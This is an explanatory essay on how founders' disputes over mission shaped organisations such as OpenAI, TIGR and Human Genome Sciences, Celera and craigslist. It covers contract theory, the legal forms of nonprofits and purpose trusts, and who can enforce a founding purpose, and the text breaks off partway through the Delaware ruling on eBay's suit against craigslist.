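# How disputes among founders over mission have shaped organisations that develop powerful technologies

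## What founders agree on, and who can enforce it

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Elon Musk, one of its founders, gave it about $44 million between 2015 and 2017, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. Musk later claimed that its leaders had promised in return to chart a safer and more open course than profit-driven technology companies, according to the summary of his complaint in Eldar and Orberg's *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (2025). He had signed no contract containing that promise. The two claims that reached a jury in 2026 were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (keeping a gain that in fairness belongs to someone else). The co-founders he accused, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, disputed both.

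Musk described a founding understanding, meaning what the founders took the organisation to be for and what they expected of one another, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Founders have disputed such understandings in genomics, the early web, cryptocurrency and artificial intelligence. In each case it helps to ask what the founders understood, whether and where they wrote it down, who had the power to enforce it, and what happened. That power depends largely on the organisation's legal form, which founders choose early and often for tax or fundraising reasons that have little to do with a later dispute.

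### Why founders leave the purpose vague

The founders of a laboratory cannot foresee every product, investor and scientific surprise of the next ten years, so their agreement will have gaps. Economists call such an agreement an incomplete contract. Oliver Hart, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics, worked out the consequences of these gaps with several collaborators. Their main idea, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) explains, is that a contract that cannot specify what the parties should do in some future event must instead specify who has the right to decide when they disagree. Founders can still settle who will have the last word. If they write only a broad phrase about benefiting the world, its meaning in a hard case will depend on whoever holds the right to decide.

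In Hart's theory, entrepreneurs should also make most decisions while the firm does well, and investors should gain decision rights as its performance worsens. Bank loans and venture capital contracts work roughly this way. A founder's purpose is therefore most at risk when the firm is short of money. Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny showed in 1997 that a private contractor running a public service has too strong an incentive to cut costs at the expense of quality when the contract can't specify that quality, and a mission is often just as hard to specify.

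Hart later moved on from this theory, a change VoxEU attributes to an argument by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, two other Nobel laureates. Roughly, they showed that parties who can foresee what an event would be worth to them could in principle write a contract that covers it, even if they cannot describe the event beforehand. This weakens the claim that contracts must have gaps. It matters less for founders, because their contracts do have gaps and they rarely know at the outset whether their project will be worth nothing or billions.

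Founders also leave things unwritten because they trust one another. In *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001) define relational contracts as informal agreements sustained by the value of future relationships. Even very long formal contracts depend on them. The paper cites a 1,700-page agreement between General Motors and the United Auto Workers that had important gaps, which informal agreements covered. An informal promise can depend on things that the partners see but could never prove to a judge. Two founders may both know, for example, that a laboratory has stopped being open with its results in the way they intended, but be unable to put that into a form a court would test. But no third party can enforce such a promise, so it lasts only while keeping it is worth more than breaking it.

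A simplified version of the condition shows why technology founders have particular trouble keeping informal promises. Let *g* be what a partner gains at once by breaking the promise, *d* what that partner then loses each year because the relationship has ended, and *r* the yearly interest rate. A permanent yearly loss of *d* is equivalent to losing *d*/*r* today, so the partner keeps the promise as long as *g* is smaller than *d*/*r*. If *r* is 5 percent and the partnership is worth $1 million a year more than the alternative, breaking the promise pays only if it brings more than $20 million at once. A project that was worth little when its founders made their agreement may be worth billions a few years later, which raises *g*. Founders with their own capital or offers from rivals lose less by parting, which lowers *d*. In Baker and colleagues' model, even a mediocre fallback can make a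 good informal agreement unsustainable.

Ownership also affects the temptation to break a promise. In the model, one party makes a good and another uses it. If the user owns the productive asset, the user can refuse to pay a promised bonus and keep the good. If the maker owns the asset, a user who breaks the promise has to buy the good for at least what other buyers would pay, though the maker then has a reason to spend effort on pleasing those buyers. The model is about suppliers and customers and applies to founders only by analogy, but it suggests that whichever body holds the code, the patents and the employment contracts can go back on its word and keep the work.

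A promise can also fail when both sides act in good faith. Gibbons and Henderson (2016) argue that relational contracts must solve a problem of clarity as well as one of credibility, because the partners have to know what they promised. The economist Oliver Williamson described relational contracts as "deals that start when you sign them", a remark Gibbons takes up in a separate essay. Founders who never tested their shared phrase on a hard case may discover years later that they sincerely meant different things by it.

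### Whom the directors answer to

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to serve someone else's interests or a stated purpose rather than their own interests. The organisation's legal form determines whose interests or which purpose they must serve.

Directors of an ordinary US company must serve the shareholders' interest. *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013), a note by the law firm Akin Gump, describes the traditional duty as maximising stockholder value. Shareholders may sue directors who breach their duty, either for the shareholders' own loss or on the company's behalf. A founder's view of the mission carries legal weight only through votes or through a provision in the charter or a shareholders' agreement, and each sale of new shares to investors tends to dilute the founder's votes.

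A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a public purpose named in its charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, they must also weigh the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. This duty is weaker than it sounds because the public purpose gives directors no duty to the people it is supposed to help, and a decision satisfies the balancing requirement if it is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it. Only stockholders can sue over the balance. Together they need at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In an unlisted company worth $100 billion, plaintiffs need $2 billion of stock, but once the company lists, $2 million is enough. The company must report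 to its stockholders on the public benefit at least every two years but need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it. The subchapter does not require a special majority to remove the benefit from the charter, so the ordinary rules for amending a charter apply.

A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. It may earn money but may not distribute it to owners, and its directors must serve its stated purpose. It may also control a business. Eldar and Orberg distinguish between doing so to earn income for charitable work and doing so to hold the business itself to a social mission. Under US tax law, a nonprofit that depends on one or a few large donors is usually a private foundation. It must pay out 5 percent of its assets a year and, outside narrow exceptions, faces a tax of up to 200 percent if it holds on to more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock. A public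 charity, which has a broader base of donors, faces few restrictions on controlling a company.

### Who speaks for a purpose

The nonprofit form draws on the older law of charitable trusts, under which people who hold assets for a charitable purpose may not lawfully use them for another. Courts in many states hold nonprofit corporations to much the same standard. If the purpose becomes impossible, the holders still cannot freely choose a new one. The Delaware Code (2023) requires the state's Court of Chancery to redirect the property in a way consistent with the original purposes, unless the trust document provides otherwise.

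The hard part of enforcing a charity's mission is finding someone with standing, the right to bring a particular claim before a court. Standing normally belongs to a person with a stake of their own. A charity benefits the public, or some open class such as the sick, so no individual owns the claim, and the state attorney general usually brings it on the public's behalf. Donors have usually given their money away outright, and courts tend to find that they have no remaining stake in how the charity spends it. Fellow directors can often sue, but they are also the most likely defendants.

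Much therefore depends on the attorney general's budget and willingness to act. Eldar and Orberg describe state enforcement as often weak, with limited resources and infrequent action, and the federal tax authority mostly checks whether a nonprofit qualifies for its tax exemption. In England and Wales, the Charity Commission has wider powers, including the power to investigate mismanagement and remove trustees. Denmark is among the few places where donors have a direct right to sue a foundation that fails its purpose, but most inform the regulator instead because litigation is expensive. Delaware makes an exception for settlors, the people who set up trusts. The Delaware Code (2025) lets a settlor sue to enforce a charitable trust and name others who may do so, including people not yet born. This helps a founder who created a trust much more than someone who donated to a nonprofit corporation.

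Swiss law assigns enforcement to a permanent public supervisor. A Swiss foundation is a fund of assets dedicated to a purpose and run by a board. The federal supervisor, the FSAF, says that Swiss supervision of foundations dates back to 1912 and is needed because foundations have no owners or members to check the board. At the end of 2023 it supervised 5,281 foundations with the equivalent of 21 full-time staff, or about 250 foundations per full-time position. The Swiss Civil Code requires the authority to ensure that a foundation uses its assets for the declared purpose. Since January 2024 the code has also listed who may complain to the authority: beneficiaries, creditors, the founder, donors, and current and former board members, provided they have an interest in the foundation's proper administration.

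The supervision is also purely legal, according to Jakob (2024), a law professor at the University of Zurich. The authority respects the board's margin of discretion and removes board members only as a last resort. It can stop a board from spending the endowment outside the foundation's purpose, but it will mostly leave the board to decide when founders disagree over which of two reasonable strategies serves that purpose better. Neither Swiss nor German law requires the board to be independent of the founder, but Denmark requires at least a third of the board of a foundation that controls a business to be independent of the founder and the founder's family.

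A purpose trust lets the founder choose who enforces its terms. Ordinary trusts need beneficiaries who can go to court. Since 2006 Delaware has allowed perpetual trusts for a declared purpose, which need not be charitable or benefit any identifiable person. Under the Delaware Code, the trust document can name an "enforcer" to enforce the terms, and if it names no one, the Court of Chancery can appoint one. People with a greater interest in the purpose than the general public may ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer, unless the document rules this out. Delaware law also lets the document give exclusive standing to the enforcer or another person. A founder can therefore use this clause to give a vigilant enforcer sole authority or to keep everyone who might object out of court.

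The best-known example is Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company. A purpose trust holds the voting rights and manages the company in line with its environmental aims, while a separate nonprofit directs 98 percent of the profits to conservation.

### When the right to sue runs out

Even a plaintiff with standing and a strong case can lose by suing too late. A limitation period is the time within which a claim must be brought. Legislatures set such periods because memories fade, documents disappear, and people need to know at some point that an old dispute is over. It matters a good deal whether the period starts when the wrong occurs or when the plaintiff discovers it or should have discovered it.

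Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the jury found Musk had missed a three-year limit for suing, and that it did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. Musk had argued that the limit should run from when he later discovered the alleged misconduct, but no juror agreed. According to IBTimes UK's *Jury Throws Out Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit in Under Two Hours*, he testified that he had delayed because he believed Altman's reassurances. Any founder who relies on a relational contract faces a similar risk, because partners maintain such an agreement by waiting and accepting reassurance, and the time for a legal claim may be running out while they do.

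### The routes to enforcement

Lawsuits are only one way to hold an organisation to a founding understanding, and six routes recur in practice.

- A court can order a remedy. It needs a plaintiff with standing, a claim inside the limitation period, and a duty or promise that the law recognises.
- A public official, such as an attorney general or a Swiss foundation supervisor, can act without any private plaintiff. The official also decides whether to act at all, and may settle for less than the founders wanted.
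- A board can vote to dismiss a chief executive or refuse a deal without proving anything to a judge. Some organisations reserve seats for a mission guardian, a director or trustee whom investors do not appoint and who may put the mission ahead of their returns. Eldar and Orberg warn that voting control may mean little in practice when the business depends on an outside investor for capital and staff.
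- A contract can give a named person a right of consent, for instance over a sale or a change of purpose. Lawyers often attach such rights to a special share, a class of stock that carries particular voting or appointment rights and often no claim on profits. The right covers only the events that its drafters thought of, so the problem of the incomplete contract returns.
- Exit means leaving an organisation, or credibly threatening to, as a way of contesting its direction. It requires nobody's permission, and its force depends on how badly the organisation needs the people who go.
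- A fork means copying an open project and continuing it separately under different rules. An open licence allows the copying, so the people who run the original cannot keep the work to themselves. They usually do keep the name, the money and whatever users choose to stay.

### Exit and voice

The idea of exit as a form of pressure comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which examines what people do when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Exit is quick and needs no argument. Voice ranges from private complaints to organised revolt and takes effort, but it gives managers more information, because a departure alone does not show them what went wrong.

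Hirschman is most useful on how exit and voice interact. He noticed that the Nigerian railways performed badly even though lorries competed with them for freight, and he concluded that the competition was part of the trouble. The customers who cared most about good service moved to the roads and stopped complaining, while the state covered the railway's losses. Easy exit can therefore deprive an organisation of the people best able to reform it. But voice is also weak when exit is impossible, because managers can ignore critics who cannot leave. Loyalty, in his account, keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives voice time to work. A threat to leave also carries most weight when it comes from someone known to be loyal.

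A founder who resigns in protest usually gives up a board seat and access to information, and sometimes the legal standing to sue, so the remaining directors meet less resistance. Staying preserves the founder's vote, but the founder loses leverage once colleagues stop believing the founder will leave. Departures have more influence when many people leave together, particularly if they can rebuild the work elsewhere.

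Hirschman also argued that members cannot fully exit an organisation whose output affects everybody. A customer who stops buying a bad car is rid of it, but a parent who moves a child out of a failing public school still lives among people whom that school taught. A member may stay for fear that things will get worse without them. A founder who thinks a laboratory is developing a dangerous technology is in much the same position, since what the laboratory builds can still affect the founder after they leave.

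## Genomics: Craig Venter's institute and its commercial partner, 1992–2002

The Institute for Genomic Research (TIGR) was a nonprofit laboratory in Maryland that read the genetic code of humans and microbes. The biologist Craig Venter founded it in 1992 with money from Human Genome Sciences (HGS), a new company that took the commercial rights to the institute's discoveries. Unlike most founders, the two sides agreed in writing how long the scientists would have to wait before publishing, but they still fell out over publication. In 1997 TIGR gave up more than $38 million of promised funding to end the arrangement.

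### Why an unpublished gene fragment was worth money

Venter came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. Only a few percent of human DNA carries instructions for making proteins. Instead of reading all the DNA, his group collected the working copies that cells make of their active genes, turned them back into DNA and used a machine to read a short stretch of each, called an expressed sequence tag, or gene fragment. A tag covers only part of a gene, but that is enough to tell it from other genes and to look for related genes whose function is known. Venter's first paper on the method, published in June 1991, added 347 genes to the roughly 4,000 already identified, according to Time's *Racing To Map Our DNA*.

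NIH applied for patents on the fragments that same month. Robert Cook-Deegan's *The Gene Wars* (1994), a history of the genome project, explains the reasoning of Reid Adler, the NIH lawyer in charge. To be patented, an invention must be new, useful and not obvious to a skilled person. If NIH published a fragment without filing, a patent examiner might later treat the full gene as obvious, and then nobody could patent it. Foreign patent rights also depended on filing before publication. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and ran NIH's genome centre, thought this was lunacy. He told a Senate meeting in July 1991 that the sequencing machines "could be run by monkeys". The patent office rejected the claims in August 1992.

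Adler's argument also shows why a company would pay to delay publication. While a fragment stayed private, the company could isolate the whole gene, work out what it did and file for a much stronger patent than one on the fragment alone. It could also charge drug makers for access to data that their competitors did not have.

Venter left NIH largely for lack of money. Watson first talked of giving him $5 million for large-scale sequencing, then asked him to compete with university applicants, and the review panel ranked his proposal too low to fund. In April 1991 Venter withdrew his request, complaining in a letter to Watson that the grant process could not keep up with the field. Wallace Steinberg, the chairman of the venture capital firm HealthCare Investment Corp., offered him a far larger operation, and Venter resigned from NIH in July 1992. Explaining his motive, Steinberg told reporters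 that France, England and Japan were making a tremendous effort, and that if the United States did not do the work, "that is the end of biotechnology in the U.S."

### The terms of the 1992 agreements

Steinberg's firm set up two organisations. TIGR, a nonprofit under Venter, would do the science, and Human Genome Sciences (HGS) would pay for it and sell the results. The company's annual report to US regulators, *Form 10-K* (1997), describes the agreements that the two signed in October 1992 and later amended.

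HGS promised TIGR $70 million over ten years and raised the total to about $85 million in 1993. In return, TIGR had to disclose all its significant findings to HGS, which would own the resulting inventions and patents without paying royalties. These terms also covered research that other funders had paid for. Where a government agency or charity would not let TIGR sign the rights away, HGS received an exclusive licence and owed royalties on it. Venter could still choose what TIGR studied, because HGS had no right to direct its research.

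TIGR could not publish a finding until six months after disclosing it to HGS. The wait could extend to 18 months if the finding related to a product that HGS or its partners intended to develop. For microbes, the six months began only when TIGR had handed over substantially all the results of a study, which further delayed publication of the earliest results.

Six months was not extreme at the time. Venter told Maxson, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan (2012) in an interview that NIH had its own six-month rule for releasing data, though nobody enforced it or was sure when the six months started.

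On 12 May 1993 HGS appointed William Haseltine, an AIDS researcher at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, as chairman and chief executive. Eight days later it announced a deal giving SmithKline Beecham, a large drug company, exclusive worldwide rights to drugs, vaccines and diagnostic tests developed from the gene data. HGS kept gene therapy and a few other uses. SmithKline eventually paid $125 million, including $55.1 million for shares in HGS. By February 1997 HGS had passed about $44 million to TIGR.

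Haseltine later told Frances Bishopp of the trade newspaper *BioWorld Today* that HGS had persuaded SmithKline by showing that the technology worked and "that we had the exclusive rights to it". Once SmithKline had paid for the delay in publication, HGS could not let TIGR publish faster as a favour to Venter without reducing the value of what it had sold. Venter recalled that SmithKline had pushed for the patent application on TIGR's first bacterial genome far more than HGS had.

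### What each man thought the venture was for

BioWorld reported in May 1993 that HGS would commercialise products, but that the partners meant to make all basic scientific discoveries available to other scientists. Venter had gone further in December 1992, when he told an NIH subcommittee that HGS would not patent fragments "without biological function", according to *SmithKline Beecham/HGS Gene Sequencing Collaboration* in the drug industry newsletter Pink Sheet. By February 1997 HGS had applied for patents on more than 190,000 fragments. The applications suggested functions for some of the genes, partly by comparing them with genes in public databases, but contained no laboratory evidence. HGS might have argued that a suggested function was enough to satisfy Venter's assurance. In any case, the assurance came from Venter, not HGS, and the agreements gave HGS the patent rights to use as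 it saw fit.

Haseltine saw the venture as a way to make medicines, and told BioWorld when he took over, "Our goal is to create products". At a meeting in Washington, Pink Sheet reported, he argued that publishing a gene before anyone knew its use could put later therapies at risk. Adler had made the same argument, and it had some force, because companies do not usually pay for clinical trials of a drug that anyone may copy. It is weaker as a reason to withhold everything. Venter said in 2012 that everyone knew only a handful or two of the genes would ever become drugs, and that HGS and SmithKline, unable to tell which, were in effect "buying up all the haystacks" to find a needle. He credited the fragments with one success, HGS's drug for lupus.

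Venter wanted to collect data, analyse them and then publish the data and the analysis together, as he thought scientists had always done. He objected to all of TIGR's information going to one firm, and described HGS as "sort of just the broker", a company that took TIGR's data and resold them to SmithKline at a profit. He did not object to business as such. When he left the partnership with HGS, he talked about starting an antibiotics company and signing up new commercial partners.

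That description fits 1993 better than 1997. TIGR did most of the sequencing at first, but HGS soon built a larger operation, and by 1997 Haseltine put its collection of human data at more than ten times what the two had produced together. According to MIT Technology Review's *Consulting Biotech's Oracle* (2001), he had decided that doing the work at HGS would be cheaper than paying TIGR about $10 million a year. Venter's figures for the money are also imprecise. He recalled that SmithKline paid $150 million and that TIGR received only about $30 million, but the company's filing gives $125 million and $44 million.

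### How TIGR published under the contract

Venter published a good deal despite the restrictions, partly because the drug company Merck, a competitor of SmithKline, paid Washington University in St. Louis to put gene fragments into a public database. Venter saw this as economic warfare against SmithKline, since data that everyone has cannot be sold. TIGR's agreements did not treat information as confidential if it was available elsewhere, so he could argue that TIGR was free to publish its own fragments because similar ones were already public.

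In July 1994 HGS, TIGR and SmithKline compromised by agreeing to a shared database of human gene fragments. It was open to academic scientists who signed an access agreement but closed to commercial users. It came to hold about 160,000 fragments, of which HGS had sequenced 50,000. In 1995 TIGR published the first complete genome of a free-living organism, the bacterium *Haemophilus influenzae*, and published a paper with HGS in *Nature* on about 150,000 human gene fragments.

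Meanwhile, the rest of the field was moving towards much faster release of data. At a meeting in Bermuda in 1996, leaders of the public genome project adopted a policy of releasing new human sequence every night. Venter thought the policy "anti-scientific", because it separated producing data from understanding them. TIGR nevertheless depended more and more on public grants, including one from NIH's genome institute that required nightly release. Haseltine said in 1997 that TIGR was caught between its obligations to HGS and funders who wanted either patent rights or quick publication of raw data. Venter, however, remembered only that one grant requiring nightly release.

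In October 1996 TIGR gave notice that it would end the shared database the following April, as the database agreement allowed. Its own sequences could then become public without restriction. In January 1997 TIGR and a government centre released longer sequences pieced together from fragments, reportedly more than 35,000 of them. Human Genome Sciences warned shareholders that year that TIGR might have broken its confidentiality obligations, and said it was investigating.

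### The 1997 separation and its price

The two sides parted that June before the complaint led to a lawsuit. Under their agreement (Human Genome Sciences and TIGR, 1997), HGS stopped paying TIGR and gave up its rights to TIGR's future work. TIGR could publish at once, apart from one set of data that is left blank in the public text. HGS kept the patent rights to everything TIGR had invented up to then, but gave TIGR a free licence to use the inventions for research. For four years, with some exceptions, TIGR could not work on the sequencing or therapeutic activity of proteins that HGS had designated for its own programmes. TIGR also had to pay HGS a share of the income from certain commercial deals over human therapeutic proteins signed within two years.

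HGS avoided more than $38 million in funding obligations over the next five and a half years, according to TIGR's press release (1997). That was about 45 percent of the $85 million it had promised. Venter told Bishopp that TIGR's willingness to give up the money "tells you how important it was to us".

Giving up the $38 million was somewhat less of a sacrifice than it appears. It came to about $7 million a year, and by 1997 a single NIH institute was paying TIGR between $5 million and $10 million a year for five projects on disease-causing microbes. TIGR had to do work in return for those grants, so they did not fully replace HGS's money, but TIGR could survive without its partner, which it could hardly have done in 1992. HGS also wanted to leave. Haseltine said the relationship had "greatly diminished value", and the company's president, Melvin Booth, welcomed the $38 million as extra money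 for developing products. HGS would probably have demanded more to end the partnership if it had still needed TIGR's sequencing.

Payments for TIGR's leased equipment were another source of pressure. HGS was responsible for them and was negotiating to buy some of the equipment from the leasing company. At HGS's request, TIGR had made no payments since February 1997, and the leasing company had threatened to sue TIGR. The settlement required HGS to secure the equipment for TIGR or replace it, and to cover the legal costs.

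Both sides also gave up all claims under the old agreements and promised not to criticise each other in public or private. The warm statements of 1997 are therefore poor evidence of how Venter and Haseltine felt about each other. Four years later, Haseltine's sister, an NIH official, told MIT Technology Review that the two were still in a "pissing match between alligators".

A week after the separation, TIGR released sequence data from 11 organisms, including the microbes that cause tuberculosis, malaria and cholera. Venter told Bishopp (1997) that the release showed "TIGR's independent attitude, once free of HGS".

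### The same question at Celera

In May 1998 Venter joined Perkin-Elmer, the manufacturer of his sequencing machines, to start a company later named Celera Genomics. He planned to finish the human genome by 2001 for about $300 million, while the public project expected to take until 2005 and spend $3 billion. *Human Genome*, a 1998 press summary by California Healthline, reported that Celera would share its discoveries but charge for access to its database. Venter later described the business as selling drug companies an early look at the data, for fees in the tens of millions of dollars. HGS had sold SmithKline much the same thing, but this time Venter was the seller.

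In late December 1999 Celera's parent company and the public project met to discuss combining their work. The public side offered Celera six to 12 months of exclusive use of the combined data, similar to the hold that HGS had written into its contract with TIGR. Tony White, the parent company's chief executive, turned it down. "That's pretty meaningless, isn't it?" he said when the breakdown of the talks became public in March 2000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rush to Crack Genetic Code Breeds Trouble*.

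The two sides published separately in February 2001, the public project in *Nature* and Celera in *Science*. Celera kept its sequence on its own site instead of depositing it in the public database that biologists normally use. Academic scientists could download up to one million base pairs (the paired letters of DNA) a week for free, while commercial users had to pay, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Dispute over human genome data*. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, so copying it at that rate would have taken nearly 58 years.

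Biologists learn what a gene does largely by comparing it with every other published sequence, and critics objected that this would be hard if one of the largest collections had its own terms of use. They also complained that *Science* had made an exception to its usual rules for one company. Nicholas Wade reports in *The Meaning of the Life Script* that the journal's editor accepted the arrangement on condition that scientists could freely obtain any part of the data for checking. Venter believed that the critics really wanted to deny him the prestige of a leading journal.

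In 2012 Venter said that Celera had sequenced the genome, analysed it, published a paper and released the data over nine months. The dates do not support this. Celera published the paper nearly eight months after the White House announcement in June 2000 that the sequence was substantially complete, and its customers had access to the data in the meantime. Under HGS's terms TIGR would have had to wait six to 18 months, so outside scientists did not clearly get human data sooner from Celera than they would have under the contract Venter had paid to leave.

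Venter left Celera in January 2002, as its parent company shifted it from selling data towards developing drugs. HGS had made the same change in the 1990s. Free public data had made it harder for either company to support itself through subscriptions.

### Whether the contract prevented the dispute or caused it

Venter wanted to release data once he had analysed them. He kept to this position with both HGS, which wanted to wait longer, and the public project, which wanted immediate release. The contract did not create this disagreement about publishing, and no wording that he and Steinberg could have chosen in 1992 would have made him and Haseltine agree on what the data were for.

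The contract widened the quarrel by covering too much for too long. It gave HGS rights to all of TIGR's research for ten years, whoever paid for it. According to Haseltine, TIGR stopped working on human fragments after April 1994 and concentrated on microbes and plants, many of them of no medical value. HGS then held rights to a growing body of publicly funded research that it had little interest in, and TIGR's other funders had to work around those rights. A clause limited to human genes, or to research that HGS paid for, would have removed much of the friction, and HGS would have lost little. The contract also fixed a six-month waiting period, which was roughly the public standard when the parties agreed to it, but four years later that standard was one night.

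The written terms also did much to contain the quarrel. Venter never had to prove what Steinberg had promised him over a handshake. The confidentiality exception and the right to end the database gave him ways to publish without an open breach, although HGS suspected that he had gone further than the terms allowed. Each side knew roughly what it would lose by parting, so they could trade the remaining payments for the remaining rights. Nobody could enforce what stayed out of the contract, such as the assurance about patents and the promise to make basic discoveries available, and the scientists who were supposed to benefit from these had no agreement with anyone.

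TIGR's legal separation from HGS mattered at least as much as the publication clause. HGS had no right to control the institute, so it could not replace Venter when he became difficult, and when the partnership ended he kept the laboratory, its staff and everything it discovered afterwards. At Celera he ran someone else's business, and the database stayed with the company when he left in 2002.

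## craigslist and Wikipedia: two early websites and the question of revenue

craigslist and Wikipedia both grew into enormous free services in the years around 2000, and both could have earned much more money than they did. In each case the founders fell out with a partner or with their contributors over whether to earn it. At craigslist the dispute began with a gift of shares.

### The shares that Craig Newmark gave away

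Craig Newmark, a software engineer in San Francisco, started an email list of local events in 1995. It became craigslist, the most widely used site for classified advertisements in the United States. Although craigslist was a for-profit company, Newmark and its chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, ran it largely as a community service. Nearly all listings were free and the company sold no advertising space. It charged employers for job listings in a few cities and, later, brokers for apartment listings in New York. It regularly asked users whether they would object to a new fee, according to the Wall Street Journal report *EBay Buys Stake in Craigslist* (Wingfield, 2004).

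In 1999 Newmark gave a minority stake to Phillip Knowlton, who worked with him. He wanted a check on himself in case he went "middle-aged crazy", he explained in a blog post quoted in *Corporate Purposes in a Free Enterprise System*, a Yale Law Journal comment (Wishnick, 2012). He thought the gift was safe because everyone agreed that the shares had "only symbolic value, not dollar value". That agreement had no legal force, and Newmark later learned that Knowlton had the right to sell his shares.

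By 2002 Knowlton was one of craigslist's three shareholders and directors, and that year he began pressing the other two, Newmark and Buckmaster, to charge for more of the site. They resisted. In July 2003 his lawyer sent them a list of "business alternatives", which included selling his stake to a competitor, an option Knowlton called non-friendly persuasion. Judge William Chandler set out this history in the ruling that later settled the dispute, *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster* (2010). By the end of 2003 Knowlton was looking for buyers. According to a Q&A that craigslist published after the sale, Newmark and Buckmaster would have preferred to buy his stake themselves, but their means were "relatively modest".

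### What eBay bought

The auction company eBay agreed in May 2004 to pay Knowlton $15 million. It also wanted contractual protections that only Newmark and Buckmaster could give, and they did not want Knowlton to collect all the money while they gave up rights. eBay eventually paid $32 million, with $16 million going to Knowlton and $8 million each to Newmark and Buckmaster. After the sale in August 2004, Newmark owned 42.6 percent of craigslist, Buckmaster 29 percent and eBay 28.4 percent.

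Newmark and Buckmaster believed that eBay had accepted their way of running the site. Newmark told Wingfield that eBay had agreed not to meddle with the policy on fees. Meg Whitman, eBay's chief executive, had assured them in July that it would be content with a minority stake. Inside eBay, however, a strategy presentation described craigslist's "tremendous untapped monetization potential", and many executives thought an acquisition was inevitable. Pierre Omidyar, eBay's founder, took a seat on the craigslist board and understood that the long-term plan was a takeover.

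The two sides discovered how far apart they were at a board meeting in March 2005. Newmark and Buckmaster said they expected eBay to appreciate their mission and to accept a three-year "getting to know you" period. Omidyar decided that the two sides' expectations did not match, and he resigned that November. Newmark testified in 2009 that eBay had begun to go back on its promises within months of the purchase (Chase, 2009, *Craigslist founder says eBay reneged on promises*).

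The shareholders' agreement did not commit eBay to the mission. Its most detailed terms concerned competition, because eBay would probably not have invested without the freedom to run classified sites of its own. The agreement let it do so at a price. If eBay opened a site with job listings in the United States and did not withdraw them within 90 days of a formal notice, it would lose three things:

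- its veto over changes to the company's charter that hurt it, over new share issues and over several other decisions;
- its right to buy enough of any new shares to keep its percentage;
- its right of first refusal, meaning the right to match an outside offer, on shares that Newmark or Buckmaster wanted to sell.

In return, Newmark and Buckmaster would lose their right of first refusal on eBay's shares, and eBay could sell to anyone.

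### Why 28 percent was enough for one seat

The agreement also did not promise eBay a board seat. eBay had one because craigslist elected directors by cumulative voting, which gives each share one vote for every open seat and lets a shareholder cast all of those votes for a single candidate.

Suppose craigslist has 100 shares and three open seats, which makes 300 votes. eBay's 28.4 shares carry 85.2 votes, and it gives them all to one candidate. Newmark and Buckmaster's 71.6 shares carry 214.8 votes. To shut eBay out, they need more than 85.2 votes for each of three candidates, or more than 255.6 in all, which they do not have. If they split their votes evenly, each of their candidates gets 71.6, and eBay's candidate comes first.

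In general, a shareholder with a fraction *x* of the shares, voting for *N* seats, can put *Nx* votes (counting all the shares as one) behind one candidate. The other shareholders have *N*(1 − *x*) votes to spread over *N* rivals, or 1 − *x* each. The shareholder is therefore sure of a seat if *Nx* is greater than 1 − *x*, which is true when *x* is greater than 1/(*N* + 1). The threshold is 25 percent when three seats are open, so eBay's 28.4 percent was enough to guarantee it a seat, but it would not be enough when only one seat is open and the threshold is 50 percent.

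### Kijiji and the three defences

On 29 June 2007 eBay launched a classifieds site called Kijiji in 220 American cities. Evidence at the trial suggested that eBay had used craigslist's confidential information to plan the site. For instance, an eBay lawyer had forwarded three years of craigslist's financial statements to the team preparing the launch. craigslist sent its formal notice on the day of the launch, and eBay let the 90 days run out.

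In July Buckmaster wrote to Whitman asking to "gracefully unwind the relationship" by having eBay sell its shares to craigslist or another investor. Whitman refused and offered to buy the rest of craigslist instead. Newmark and Buckmaster then spent six months planning a response with their lawyers and kept it from eBay. On 1 January 2008 they approved three measures.

- They staggered the board, so that shareholders would elect one director a year for a three-year term. This raised the threshold for a guaranteed seat from 25 percent to 50 percent.
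- They had the company offer one new share for every five on which a shareholder granted it a right of first refusal. The two of them accepted and eBay declined, so eBay's stake fell to 24.9 percent. Even with all three seats open, it would now have had 74.7 votes for its candidate against 75.1 for each of theirs. The evidence suggested that they had chosen the ratio of one to five to bring eBay just below 25 percent.
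- They adopted a rights plan, usually called a poison pill. If eBay, Newmark or Buckmaster acquired even another 0.01 percent of the company, or anyone else reached 15 percent, each existing share would carry a right to buy two more for a tiny fraction of a cent. The threat of this dilution stopped eBay from buying more shares and from selling its whole stake to one buyer.

eBay sued in Delaware in April 2008. Newmark and Buckmaster controlled the company together, so they owed fiduciary duties to eBay as a minority shareholder, and eBay argued that all three measures breached those duties. craigslist sued eBay in California a few weeks later over the alleged misuse of its information.

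### What the court struck down and what it upheld

In September 2010, Chandler ruled in the Delaware Court of Chancery, upholding the staggered board and cancelling the other two measures. He judged each measure by a different standard, and much of the outcome depended on which standard applied.

Chandler reviewed the staggered board under the business judgment rule, under which a court leaves a decision alone if it has any rational business purpose. Keeping a competitor out of confidential board discussions met that test. Delaware law does not entitle minority shareholders to a director, and eBay had given up its veto over charter changes when it chose to compete. Chandler thought eBay was seeking in court a permanent board seat that it had failed to negotiate.

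Newmark and Buckmaster had to prove that the share offer was entirely fair because, as directors, they had approved issuing shares to themselves. They argued that every shareholder had received the same offer. But they already held rights of first refusal over each other's shares, so they gave up very little by granting one to the company. eBay would have had to give up its freedom to sell its shares. It refused, so its percentage stake fell and theirs rose.

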